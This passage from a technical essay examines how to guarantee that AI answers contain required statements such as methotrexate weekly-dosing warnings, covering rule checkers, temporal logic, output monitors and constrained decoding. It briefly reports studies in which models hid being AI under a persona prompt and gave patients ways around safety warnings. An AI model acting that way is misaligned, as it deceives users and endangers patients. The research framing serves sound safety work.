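The simplest rule is an **exact string**. The output must contain the characters "Take methotrexate once a week. Do not take it every day." A few lines of code can check this without a language model. Developers must decide whether a line break or a different apostrophe counts as a mismatch, but after that the verdict is the same every time. Output A fails this rule, even though it tells the patient to take the tablets once a week and never every day. The rule also accepts an answer that contains the approved sentences and later contradicts them. An exact string works best when the system itself inserts the sentence, or when the law prescribes the words,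 as FCA rules do.

A **template with slots** fixes most of the words and leaves blanks for facts about the patient:

*Take [number] tablets of [strength] mg, a total of [dose] mg, once a week on [day]. Do not take methotrexate on any other day.*

The program first matches the fixed words and then checks each slot. The day must be one of seven words and match the day on the prescription. The number of tablets times their strength must equal the dose, so "3 tablets of 2.5 mg, a total of 7.5 mg" passes and "3 tablets of 10 mg, a total of 7.5 mg" fails. This check catches arithmetic errors, which can't occur in a fully fixed sentence. The template still rejects every correct paraphrase, and it can't be used for a prescription that names no day. The program will also accept a wrong dose if the prescription record contains the same error.

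A **proposition** specifies only the meaning, such as *the answer tells the patient to take methotrexate on one day a week and not daily*. Output A now passes, and so does an answer in Spanish. The New York notice has this form. But the checker then needs a model to judge meaning, and that model will make mistakes. Whoever writes the proposition must also decide whether doubtful cases such as "7.5 mg a week" pass.

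A **conditional rule** adds a trigger to any of these. In logical notation, where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then":

asks how to take methotrexate ∧ takes it for rheumatoid arthritis ⇒ states weekly ∧ ¬states daily

The trigger exempts answers to cancer patients, but it gives the checker one more thing to get wrong.

### Recognising when the statement is due

A search for the words "methotrexate" and "arthritis" is a weak trigger. It misses a user who writes "MTX" or "my arthritis tablets", and it fires for somebody with rheumatoid arthritis who takes methotrexate for lymphoma. The trigger has to identify what the medicine is for, not just which diseases the message mentions.

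The two errors do different harm. If the system misses an arthritis patient, it never applies the requirement, so an answer like Output B goes out without failing any check. If the system mistakes a lymphoma patient for an arthritis patient, it changes a correct answer into a wrong schedule. So the trigger has its own detection rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose the trigger recognises 95% of the conversations in which the weekly statement is due, and the checker catches 80% of the faulty answers in those conversations. If faulty answers are equally common in the conversations the trigger misses, the two together catch 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of faulty answers.

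A trigger also needs a third value, unknown, for users who don't mention what the medicine is for. Treating unknown as false omits the warning for all of these users, including arthritis patients who need it, while treating it as true gives some cancer patients the wrong instruction. The assistant can look up the prescription if it has access to one. Otherwise it can ask what the medicine is for, or give an approved text that tells arthritis patients about weekly dosing and refers cancer patients to their treatment team.

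### RvLLM: logical rules with predicates in plain language

Zhang and colleagues designed RvLLM so that experts in a field, even those with little training in programming, could write conditional rules of this kind. An expert first defines *predicates*, statements with a blank that can be true or false of an object, and describes each in ordinary language. One of their examples comes from Singapore's railway regulations:

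- InRailway(*x*): a person *x* is in some part of railway premises.
- ChewGum(*x*): a person *x* consumes or attempts to consume chewing gum or bubble gum.

The rule is InRailway(*x*) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(*x*). It applies to every person the text mentions.

RvLLM then works in four steps. In the first, a language model that Zhang and colleagues call the perception agent reads the conversation and the answer, lists the objects in them, and assigns each predicate True, False or Unknown. In their example, Alex chews gum on a crowded train until a jolt sends the gum onto a stranger's shirt. The agent sets InRailway to True for both people. It sets ChewGum to True for Alex and Unknown for the stranger, because nothing in the story shows whether the stranger was chewing gum.

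The second step splits each rule into rules with a single conclusion. The left side of a rule may list alternatives and the right side may list several requirements, so "Arthritis or psoriasis ⇒ weekly and not daily" becomes four rules, one for each pairing of a disease with a requirement. If the right side offers a choice, as in "*A* ⇒ *C* or *D*", the program writes two rules: "*A* and not *C* ⇒ *D*" and "*A* and not *D* ⇒ *C*".

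The third step is forward chaining, a method from rule-based expert systems. The program looks for a rule whose conditions are all true, adds the rule's conclusion to its list of true statements, and repeats until nothing new follows. If a statement ends up both true and false, the program reports an inconsistency. For Alex, the rule yields "Alex is not chewing gum", which contradicts what the agent read.

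In the last step, RvLLM takes conclusions that the text neither confirms nor denies and asks the model it is checking whether they are true. Suppose the model has written that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. One rule is that if *x* > *y* and *z* > 0, then *xz* > *yz*. With *z* = 10, RvLLM derives by forward chaining that 151.2 is greater than 152, and asks the model whether this is true. If the model answers no, it has contradicted itself. RvLLM cannot calculate, so it can detect the contradiction but not the correct order of the numbers, and a model that makes the same mistake both times passes the check.

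The system can handle missing information in two ways. Level 1 skips a rule whenever any condition on its left side has no truth value. In Level 2, the perception agent supplies missing objects that make the condition true, such as the 10 in the example. In a medicines assistant, Level 1 would skip the weekly rule, without reporting it, whenever the user doesn't mention a diagnosis.

### What RvLLM detected in three experiments

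In the first experiment, 13 language models judged 304 short scenarios, of which 280 broke Singapore's railway regulations and 24 did not. A research scientist spent three days encoding 31 of the 53 regulations. Zhang and colleagues compared each model alone with the same model plus RvLLM. The combination counted as finding a violation if either the model or RvLLM found it. The model being tested also served as the perception agent.

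The detection rate rose for every model, by between 15.7 and 50.2 percentage points. GPT 4.1 went from 57.7% to 81.1%, and DeepSeek-V3, the best of the group, from 78.3% to 94.0%. False alarms rose for six of the 13 models. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest increase in both rates, with detection rising from 37.0% to 87.2% and false alarms from zero to 17.4%. There were so few lawful scenarios that this increase in false alarms amounts to about four verdicts.

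The logic probably contributes less than these gains suggest, because adding a second check can never lower the detection rate when either check can raise the flag. A fairer comparison would have given each model a second attempt without the rules, for instance by asking about the regulations one at a time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms mainly to wrong or incomplete readings by the perception agent, not to the rules.

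The second experiment used 100 random questions about which of two numbers is larger, again with each model as its own perception agent. RvLLM missed one wrong answer from GPT 4.1 mini and three from GPT 4.1 nano. Seven of its ten flags for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 were on correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter version failed at extraction on all 100 questions, so the logic had no input.

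In the third experiment, twelve models solved 40 inequalities from A-level examination papers, and RvLLM checked the worked solutions against rules for three common mistakes: wrong factorisation, faulty analysis of intervals and unchecked endpoints. RvLLM did best on the smallest Qwen model, where it detected 12 of the 23 wrong solutions (52.2%). For the other models it detected between 10% and 50%, often out of only a handful of errors.

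Only 15 of those 23 wrong solutions contained a mistake that the three rules covered. Using the same logic in both runs, RvLLM found 12 of the 15 when DeepSeek-V3 read the text and 5 when a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did. Incomplete rules therefore accounted for eight misses in each run, and reading errors accounted for three more with DeepSeek-V3 and ten more with Qwen.

All of these models are now old, and current ones would presumably read better, but the dependence on the reader remains.

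### Unknown is not false

RvLLM makes the open-world assumption, so it treats any statement the text doesn't establish as unknown rather than false. This matters a great deal for required content, where the check must detect missing statements.

Suppose a pharmacist writes the methotrexate rule about the patient: *if a patient takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, the patient takes it once a week*. In Output C, the assistant tells the patient to take it once a day. The perception agent sets "takes it once a week" to False, forward chaining derives True, and RvLLM reports the contradiction. Output B gives no schedule, so "takes it once a week" is Unknown. Forward chaining again derives True, but this time nothing contradicts it. RvLLM then queries the model on whether the patient should take methotrexate once a week. The model, which may well have learned the right schedule, answers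 yes. The check finds no inconsistency, and Output B goes to the patient without the warning.

A required statement can be written as a rule about the answer's text: *if a patient takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis and asks how to take it, the answer states that the patient takes it once a week*. The checker has the whole answer, so if it can't find the statement, it can conclude that the statement is absent. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. The rule's condition must stay open-world, because a user who doesn't mention a diagnosis may still have one.

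| | Statement found | Statement not found |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger true** | Release | Repair |
| **Trigger false** | Check that the statement does no harm | Release |
| **Trigger unknown** | Look up or ask, or use text that covers both cases | Look up or ask, or use text that covers both cases |

The lower left cell covers the lymphoma patient who gets the arthritis schedule. The table applies only when the checker can determine whether the statement is present. If it can't determine whether an ambiguous sentence gives the weekly instruction, the safe course is to treat the statement as missing.

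*SoK* lists a similar open problem in fact-checking systems, which conflate "refuted", where evidence contradicts a claim, with "unsupported", where no evidence settles it. If a system reported both as "false", a developer couldn't tell whether to correct the answer or look for more information.

### Rules over a whole conversation

A program can't check the New York notice from a single reply, because it also needs the time of the last notice. Similarly, it needs earlier messages to apply the methotrexate rule when the user mentions arthritis in the first message and asks about tablets in the fifth.

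*Past-time temporal logic* extends ordinary logic with operators that refer to earlier events in a sequence. *Once p* is true if *p* is true now or was true earlier. *p since q* is true if *q* was true at some point and *p* has been true at every point after it. TemporalGuard, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a past-time temporal logic, enforces such constraints on a conversation up to the time of the check.

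Suppose the assistant needn't state the weekly rule in every reply, but must repeat it after a change of prescription. Let *W* mean that the assistant states the rule and *N* that the user reports a new prescription. Whenever the assistant names a dose, "*¬N since W*" must be true, meaning that the assistant has stated the rule and the user hasn't reported a new prescription since then.

| Turn | Event | *Once W* | *¬N since W* |
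|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Assistant states the weekly rule | True | True |
| 4 | Assistant names a dose | True | True |
| 5 | User reports a new prescription | True | False |
| 6 | Assistant names a dose, without the weekly rule | True | False: fault |

The reply in turn 6 would satisfy the simpler condition *once W*. The program can evaluate either column without rereading the conversation. "*¬N since W*" is true at a given turn if *W* is true there, or if *N* is false there and the formula was true one turn earlier, so the program needs to store only one true-or-false value, however long the conversation becomes.

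The operators can include time limits if the program has a clock. The New York reminder can then be written as "while the interaction continues, *once notice* within the past three hours". If the last notice appeared at 9:00 and the user next writes at 12:10, a program that runs only when a message arrives detects the breach ten minutes late, so the system also needs a timer. The rule must also specify whether an interaction "continues" while the user is silent for two hours. California's "periodically" can't be written this way because it sets no limit after which a missing notice becomes a violation.

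*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested using an LLM judge, instead of a program, to check rules against synthetic sequences of events. The judges became less accurate as the relevant events got further apart, as the number of rules rose and as each step contained more propositions. The paper's own monitoring tool, TRAC, was not included in these tests because it makes no mistakes if the labels are correct. The result supports having a model label each turn and a program keep track of time and order, but it is not evidence that the model's labels are accurate.

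Other systems apply temporal rules while the model is still writing. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, which translates the rules into first-order logic and checks them with a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can all be true together. If the model starts to generate a forbidden action, Agent-C backtracks and samples a permitted one. This suits an agent that must confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund. A program can directly read an action's name and parameters, unlike a dosing instruction in prose.

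### From text to proposition

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks as part of its Bedrock platform. A customer uploads a policy document, and a language model drafts variables, each described in plain language, and logical rules that connect them. The customer then reviews the draft. When the assistant answers a question, a model translates the question and answer into values for the variables, and a solver tests those values against the rules. The possible verdicts include valid, invalid, and a third for answers that are consistent with the rules but don't follow from them in every case.

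Amazon advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy, which is an upper limit rather than an average. The figure doesn't separate missed faults from false alarms, and buyers who care about omissions need that distinction. Rules about the policy itself also have the same problem with Output B, because an answer that gives no schedule doesn't contradict any rule about schedules.

In RvLLM, TRAC and Amazon's service, a model translates the text into propositions, sometimes wrongly, and exact logic then checks them. Ferrando's *Watchdogs and Oracles* makes the general point that language models are very good at translating ordinary language into formal notation but still make errors and carry no formal guarantees. The verdict is therefore guaranteed to be correct under the rules only if the propositions match the text. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "Many people with arthritis take methotrexate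 once a week." The model may record that the answer states the weekly instruction. The solver then correctly derives that the answer meets the requirement, although the answer hasn't told this patient what to do.

Reading errors also accumulate. For the conditional methotrexate rule, the reader must decide whether the user asks how to take the medicine, whether the medicine is for arthritis and whether the answer states the weekly schedule. If it gets each one right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right in 0.95³, or about 86%, of cases. A longer rule gives the reader more chances to make an error, though not every error changes the verdict.

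The required statement is translated into a rule once, and each answer is translated into propositions when it is checked. A pharmacist can examine, correct and approve the rule before launch, but nobody supervises the translation of each answer. Narrow predicates make that second translation easier. "The answer tells this patient to take methotrexate on only one day each week" leaves less to interpret than "the answer gives correct dosing advice", and a pharmacist can label a few hundred sample answers against it to measure how often the translation is wrong.

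## Why is blocking not enough when something must be said?

A checker can stop a forbidden sentence before it reaches the reader, but stopping a text that lacks a required statement does not supply the statement. Computer security researchers have worked out which requirements a program can enforce by halting another program and which need stronger powers, and their results apply to text with few changes.

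### Safety and liveness

Suppose a language model writes an answer as a finite sequence of tokens followed by an end marker. A *monitor* between the model and the reader receives the tokens one by one and can pass them on, withhold them or add its own.

Let *P* be the set of acceptable texts and *R* the required statement. For now, *R* counts as present only if its exact words appear, so a simple program can check for it. A *prefix* of a text is its beginning up to any point, and the empty text is a prefix of every text.

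The definitions here follow Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). *P* is a *safety property* if every unacceptable text goes wrong at a point from which it can't recover:

*if σ is not in P, then σ has a prefix σ′ such that no text beginning with σ′ is in P.*

"The answer never contains the words 'once a day'" is a safety property, because no later words can remove those three. *P* is a *liveness property* if no text is ever beyond repair:

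*for every finite text σ, some text beginning with σ is in P.*

"The answer contains *R*" is a liveness property, not a safety property, because adding *R* to the end of any text makes it acceptable. Output B, the methotrexate answer that omits weekly dosing, is unacceptable, but adding one sentence would fix it.

### What halting can and cannot enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule, and proved that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next. If the steps so far are unacceptable but later steps could make them acceptable, the monitor must still terminate the program, because the program might otherwise stop at that point. Terminating it also prevents the later steps that would have made the execution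 acceptable.

Schneider's example is a customer who pays for a service. After the payment, a monitor can block the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't guarantee the service, because the seller may do nothing.

Ligatti and colleagues call a monitor that can only accept the next step or halt the program a *truncation automaton*. They test it against two standards. *Soundness* means that every released output satisfies the requirement. *Transparency* means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any output that already satisfies the requirement. The strictest version requires the monitor to release such outputs word for word.

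A short example shows why a truncation automaton can't meet both standards for "contains *R*". To keep the sequences short, treat each sentence as one token:

- *w*: "Swallow the tablets with water."
- *R*: "Take methotrexate once a week. Do not take it every day."
- *b*: "You will need regular blood tests."

The model may be writing *w R b*, which is acceptable, or *w b*, which is not. Both begin with *w*, so the monitor can't distinguish them when *w* arrives. If it passes *w* on and the text turns out to be *w b*, the reader has a text without *R*, and halting can't add it. If it halts before *w*, it blocks the acceptable text *w R b*.

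Ligatti and colleagues generalize the argument by showing that a truncation automaton can't enforce any property for which an unacceptable sequence can be extended into an acceptable one. "Contains *R*" is always such a property, because a text that lacks *R* becomes acceptable once *R* is added. They also show that truncation automata can enforce, with word-for-word transparency, exactly those safety properties that the empty sequence satisfies and for which a program can decide whether a given finite sequence is acceptable.

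Some current guardrails can only let a model's output continue or block it. *FreoStream* (2026) describes one that judges each token safe or unsafe as the model generates it. This can cut off harmful content, but even with perfect judgement it could never make an answer mention required information, such as weekly dosing.

### Can the requirement be turned into a safety property?

One attempt is to require *R* to appear within the first 50 tokens. If shorter texts without *R* count as acceptable so far, this is a safety property, because no continuation can repair a text whose first 50 tokens lack *R*. A halting monitor can enforce it by stopping the text before the fiftieth token, but the reader then gets a fragment that satisfies the rule and contains no warning.

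Halting doesn't help if the deadline is measured in seconds. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues separate actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. They show that a halting monitor can't enforce "every request is followed by a delivery within three time units", although this is a safety property. When the deadline is about to pass, there is no action the monitor can block to prevent the violation. A rule that a chatbot must give a crisis referral within ten seconds of a message would have the same problem.

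A stronger attempt to make blocking sufficient is to hold back the whole answer and treat its release as a single action. "No released answer lacks *R*" is then a safety property, and blocking enforces it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a similar result for gates that decide whether to allow an AI agent's actions, such as payments, before they take effect. If these gates have reliable information about whether each action is allowed, they can enforce exactly the safety policies that their memory and rules can represent.

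Blocking Output B in this way does protect the patient from an incomplete answer, but it is enough only if silence is safe.

### Edit automata

An *edit automaton* can suppress tokens from the model and insert others. It passes a token on by inserting a copy and suppressing the original. It can also suppress a run of tokens until the text becomes acceptable, then insert everything it held back. Ligatti and colleagues compare this to a database transaction, whose changes become visible only once it is complete.

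This makes edit automata much more powerful than truncation automata. When every sequence is finite, as answers are, an edit automaton can enforce any property that the empty text satisfies and that a program can decide for every finite text. In one example from the 2005 paper, a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. This policy has the same form as "any answer must contain *R*".

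The empty text has to be acceptable because the automaton produces nothing until it receives an action from the program. A text system can largely avoid this problem because even an empty answer normally comes with an end marker, and the monitor can insert *R* when the marker arrives.

If the model crashes, it may not produce an end marker, so the monitor needs a clock. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for a car's cruise control. In one example, the gap to the car ahead falls below 100 metres at 5.22 seconds, between two commands from the controller. The monitor inserts its own command to stop accelerating and hold the speed. A text monitor could similarly insert *R* if no token had arrived for ten seconds.

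### Holding back or streaming

Two simple monitors enforce "contains *R*" in different ways.

The holding monitor keeps every token in a buffer until *R* arrives. It then releases the buffer and passes on the rest of the text as it comes. If the text ends without *R*, it discards the buffer.

The streaming monitor passes on each token immediately and records whether *R* has appeared. If the text ends without *R*, it adds *R*.

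| Text | Token from the model | Reader has, with the holding monitor | Reader has, with the streaming monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w R b* | *w* | nothing | *w* |
| | *R* | *w R* | *w R* |
| | *b* | *w R b* | *w R b* |
| | end marker | *w R b* | *w R b* |
| *w b* | *w* | nothing | *w* |
| | *b* | nothing | *w b* |
| | end marker | nothing | *w b R* |

Both monitors leave the acceptable text unchanged, so both are transparent. For the text without *R*, the holding monitor outputs nothing. A real system would send a fallback, or add *R* to the buffered text and release it. The holding monitor can put *R* anywhere in the text because the reader has seen none of it, while the streaming monitor can only add *R* after what the reader has already seen.

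The streaming monitor's advantage is speed. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) use the term *precise enforcement* for a monitor that passes on each action of a valid sequence before it considers the next. They consider this the right standard when a delay would change how an application behaves, which is common in interactive programs. A delay only inconveniences a reader. The holding monitor delays the output until *R* arrives, so the wait is short if the model opens with *R* and lasts for the whole generation if *R* comes last.

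*SentGuard* (2026) checks each completed sentence for harmful content while the model continues writing, and releases only sentences that pass. This shortens the wait, but it works because a harmful sentence can be detected on its own. Every sentence in Output B would pass this kind of check, because the output's fault is that a required sentence is missing.

The holding monitor handles interruptions better than the streaming monitor. If the connection drops or the reader closes the app after *w b*, the streaming monitor can't deliver *R*, so its soundness depends on the reader staying until the end. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) classifies actions by whether a monitor can insert them, suppress them, do both or only observe them. Under this scheme, the monitor can both insert and suppress a token in the buffer. Once the token is on the screen, the monitor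 can add to the text but can't remove the token. The monitor can only observe a dropped connection.

The two monitors also respond differently when the model states *R* in other words. Output A, for example, gives the weekly instruction without the exact words of *R*. The streaming monitor adds *R* at the end, so the patient reads the instruction twice. The holding monitor never finds *R* and discards a correct answer. Checking for exact words therefore does much less harm with streaming than with holding.

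The 2003 paper allows a system to treat different sequences as equivalent if they have the same effect, so repeating an action may not count as a change. Its example is closing a file twice in succession. But repeating a dosing instruction in different words can mislead a patient. If an answer about methotrexate says "Take three tablets on Monday" and the monitor adds "Take 7.5 mg once a week", the patient could read these as two separate doses. Somebody who knows the medicine has to decide which repetitions are safe.

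### When the text must not contradict the required statement

Output C tells the patient to take methotrexate once a day, so adding *R* produces an answer that gives both schedules. The requirement should be "contains *R* and nothing that contradicts *R*". This isn't a safety property, because Output B violates it but can be repaired by adding a sentence. If a contradiction counts as irreparable, it isn't a liveness property either, because some texts can then never be extended to satisfy it.

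Suppose the model writes *R d*, where *d* is "Take one tablet every morning". The holding monitor stops holding output when *R* arrives, so it lets *d* through. The monitor could check later sentences and suppress *d*, but some contradictions develop gradually. For example, "Take methotrexate once a week" appears to meet the requirement until the text continues with "for the first month, then every day".

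Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, solves a simpler version of this problem for forbidden text patterns. In one example, a monitor must stop any text that contains both the word "color" and the word "shape". The text arrives in four chunks:

1. "color" matches the first word, but only provisionally, because the word may not be finished.
2. "s" and a space turn it into "colors", and the match disappears.
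3. "color" and a space produce a match that no later text can undo.
4. "shape" completes the forbidden pair, so the monitor withholds this chunk.

The monitor makes its final decision at the fourth chunk, even though the next letter might have been another "s". In 101,653 test cases, Frost's monitor always made the same decision as a program that reread the whole text after every chunk. This shows only that the monitor applies its patterns correctly. Frost doesn't claim that it recognises harmful meaning.

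With patterns like these, the next character determines whether a word has ended. But the meaning of an instruction can change until the text ends, because a later sentence can always qualify or reverse it. A match for *R* is therefore provisional until then, and a monitor that has to rule out contradictions must hold back the whole answer until it is complete.

A streaming monitor can't undo a contradiction that only becomes clear after a reader, such as a patient, has seen the sentences involved. Ray gives a parallel example with the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". An edit automaton can hold back the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate can't do this if payments take effect immediately. It can't retract a payment it has let through, and blocking the payment would disrupt a sequence in which the confirmation was about to follow.

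The monitor can still add a correction. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, calls this kind of response *runtime adaptation*. The monitor may let a violation happen and then act to limit its effects, whereas enforcement prevents the violation. A streaming monitor can satisfy the requirement this way if the requirement allows corrected answers. Allowing them would be a poor rule for dosing instructions, because a patient who stops reading before the correction has only the wrong instruction.

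### Which parts need a judgement about meaning

To leave Output A alone, a monitor must detect that the output already gives the weekly instruction in other words, so transparency depends on a judgement about meaning. Ligatti and colleagues require that equivalent outputs either both satisfy the property or both fail it. Judged by meaning, Output A and a version with the approved wording are equivalent, but only the second contains the exact words of *R*. The designer can define both the requirement and equivalence by exact words, which a simple program can check. If both are defined by meaning, the program needs a judge that can make mistakes.

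Ray draws a similar boundary for agents. A program can reliably enforce a cap on payments by adding up amounts, but enforcing a rule against sending emails that contain personal information depends on a fallible judge. Reducing the share of violations that such a judge misses generally means blocking more permitted actions. For any given miss rate, there is a lowest rate of wrongly blocked actions that any blocking rule using the same information can achieve.

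Unconditional insertion avoids the judgement by adding *R* whatever the draft says. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model that reports results from a solver. The monitor replaces the model's stated conclusion with the one computed from the solver's result, so it doesn't have to interpret the model's wording. The conclusion is then correct if the formal problem given to the solver faithfully represents the original question.

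For methotrexate, the system could put the approved sentence at the top of every answer about taking the tablets for arthritis, then stream the rest. The reader would see the sentence without waiting for the model to finish, even if the answer were interrupted later. This would cause some repetition, and the system would still have to identify correctly which answers need the sentence.

Inserting *R* guarantees that it is present, but a later sentence may still contradict it. A system can remove that risk without judging meaning by replacing the whole answer with a fixed, approved text. *Edit Automata* uses the term *conservative* for enforcement that only has to be sound, and notes that a monitor can enforce any property this way by always producing the same output, though that output is often not useful. If the system keeps any of the model's text alongside the inserted statement, it still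 needs to check for contradictions.

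## How can a required statement be put into the text?

Models include some warnings without being told to. Which ones they include depends on the model, the topic and even how the user writes, so a developer can't count on any particular statement appearing.

### What models include by default

Medical disclaimers are a well-measured example. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 medical questions that people search for online, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. In early 2025 they sent every question three times to each of 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025. They searched the answers for phrases such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" and reviewed them by hand. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer,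 because it doesn't describe the model's limits.

The share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% for models from 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure is a weak baseline because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models from the same year also differed widely. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. But none of the four models from 2025 exceeded 2.1%. Disclaimers were already rare in answers about medication safety, where even GPT-3.5 Turbo included one only 0.3% of the time.

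These figures measure default behaviour, because Sharma and colleagues didn't instruct the models to add a disclaimer. The decline therefore doesn't show that newer models are worse at following such an instruction.

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put mental health questions to 41 mostly newer models, again without instructions from a developer. An LLM judge found a disclaimer in 11% of the 35,055 answers and advice to consult a professional in 85%. Twenty-one models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. The questions and the counting method differ from those of Sharma and colleagues, so the 11% is not evidence that disclaimers have become more common again.

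Some specific warnings appeared in almost every relevant answer. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) for generalized anxiety, 539 warned of dependence, set a time limit or noted that the drug was not a first choice. Whether the models mentioned other facts depended on who seemed to be asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only medicine the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models named it in 92% of answers to questions written in a clinician's style and in 18% of answers to the same case written as a patient would type it.

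### What an explicit instruction achieves

Models are good at including required words. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, included required keywords 98% of the time and never left out a required MIT licence notice, a standard legal text in software. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. When given all 500, the best model included 68%. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a rerun from May 2026 in which newer models included all 500, and GPT 5.5 included 99% of 5,000.

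Arize sells monitoring tools for AI systems and published the rerun as a blog post, not a reviewed paper. The test also counts a word wherever it appears, so a report would score the same with "weekly" in the wrong sentence as in the right one. When the lists became very long, some models refused the task or stopped halfway through the report.

Other kinds of instruction are harder to combine. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 kinds of constraint, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs, and checked the results with simple programs. The requirement to include given words was among the most robust, with a pass rate of about 80%. With eight constraints of mixed kinds, models met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight in only 5.7% of answers. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, fell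 below 50% once there were seven constraints.

Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting every requirement is roughly the product of the separate chances. If an answer needs six statements and the model includes each with probability 95%, all six appear in about 74% of answers (0.95⁶). If a program inserts four of them, the model has to supply only two, and all six appear in about 90% of answers (0.95²).

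An instruction can also fail when another instruction conflicts with it. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six models, several of them now old, whether they were human or AI. With an ordinary prompt, most models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time. A simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut the disclosure rate to under 50% for most models, and an explicit order to hide that they were AI cut it to under 1.5% for all of them. They then added "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the prompts, but disclosure stayed below 25% where the order to hide it remained. An operator of a companion chatbot, which always has a persona, would therefore be unwise to rely on the model to give the New York notice.

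### Six methods and what each guarantees

The developer can instead have the program write the statement, restrict what the model can write, or repair the draft afterwards.

| Method | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Fixed text added by the program | The exact words |
| Template filled from a record | The exact fixed words, with values that match the record |
| Decoding constrained by a grammar or required words | Words or structure that fit the constraint, if the model finishes |
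| Schema with mandatory fields | A field of the right type, with a permitted value if the schema lists them |
| Regeneration with the checker's complaint | Nothing, until the new draft passes a check |
| Targeted editing by a second model | The exact words of the sentences outside the edit |

None of these methods guarantees that the whole text has the right meaning.

### Fixed text added by the program

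In this method the model has no part in writing the required statement:

1. The system decides that the trigger is true.
2. The program fetches the approved sentence in the user's language.
3. It places the sentence above the model's draft.

For Output B, which omits weekly dosing, the patient would now read: "Take methotrexate once a week. Do not take it every day. Take methotrexate exactly as your doctor prescribed." The rest of the answer follows unchanged. The weekly rule now appears twice in Output A, and Output C still contradicts it.

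A developer can reduce the repetition by showing the model the approved sentence and asking it to write only what comes after. This also makes a contradiction less likely, because the correct schedule is in the model's context, but a contradiction can still happen.

An answer can include the required statement and still give the wrong message, even without directly contradicting it. *MedPRESS* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated patients press a model to agree with an unsafe belief, found many answers that mentioned a risk or recommended professional care and then gave the user a way to proceed anyway. For example, a methotrexate answer could open with the approved sentence, which would satisfy a search for the required words, and then continue, "If you have missed a few weeks, one tablet a day until you catch up is usually fine."

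Readers may also ignore fixed text. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated advisory paragraphs shown under different disclaimer conditions. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 across 378 ratings and was generally high in all conditions. A specific instruction such as "Take it once a week" may well be more effective than a general disclaimer because it tells the patient what to do, but inserting it guarantees only that it appears on the screen.

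### A template filled from a trusted record

A program can use the methotrexate template to write the statement as well as to check it. It reads the prescription, confirms that the frequency is weekly and that every slot has a value, calculates the total, and produces the text:

*Take 3 tablets of 2.5 mg, a total of 7.5 mg, once a week on Monday. Do not take methotrexate on any other day.*

For Output B, the program can add this text to the draft. For Output C, it would have to replace the first instruction with the correct one.

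The program should confirm the frequency because the words "once a week" are fixed in the template. If the record holds a daily regimen for a cancer patient and the program copies only the number of tablets, the resulting instruction reads fluently but gives the wrong frequency. A missing value causes a more visible error, such as "once a week on ." If the day is missing, the program should ask the prescriber rather than print a blank or let the model fill it in.

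If the record still shows last month's dose, the template will state that dose and pass every check against the record.

### Constrained decoding

*Constrained decoding* restricts the model while it is writing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe how a program intervenes at each step:

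1. The program works out which tokens the constraint allows after the text so far.
2. The model computes its scores for the next token.
3. The program masks out every token that isn't allowed.
4. It picks a token from those that remain and adds it to the text.
5. It repeats these steps until it picks the end marker.

The constraint is often a *grammar*, a set of rules defining valid sequences. Suppose the grammar for methotrexate answers requires the approved sentence first and free text after it. The model has written "Take methotrexate once a", and its next-token probabilities are 60% for "day", 30% for "week" and 10% for "month". The grammar allows only "week", so the program picks it. This would have prevented the opening of Output C, but the free text after the approved sentence could still contain a daily schedule.

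A looser constraint requires certain words somewhere in the text. The program lets the model write freely but masks the end marker until the words have appeared. Output B could not end after the advice about bruising, because it doesn't contain "once a week". The model would have to keep writing, and it might add "Take methotrexate once a week" or "Some people take it once a week, but follow your own routine." Both satisfy the constraint. The model may also reach the length limit before it writes the words, in which case the text stops without them.

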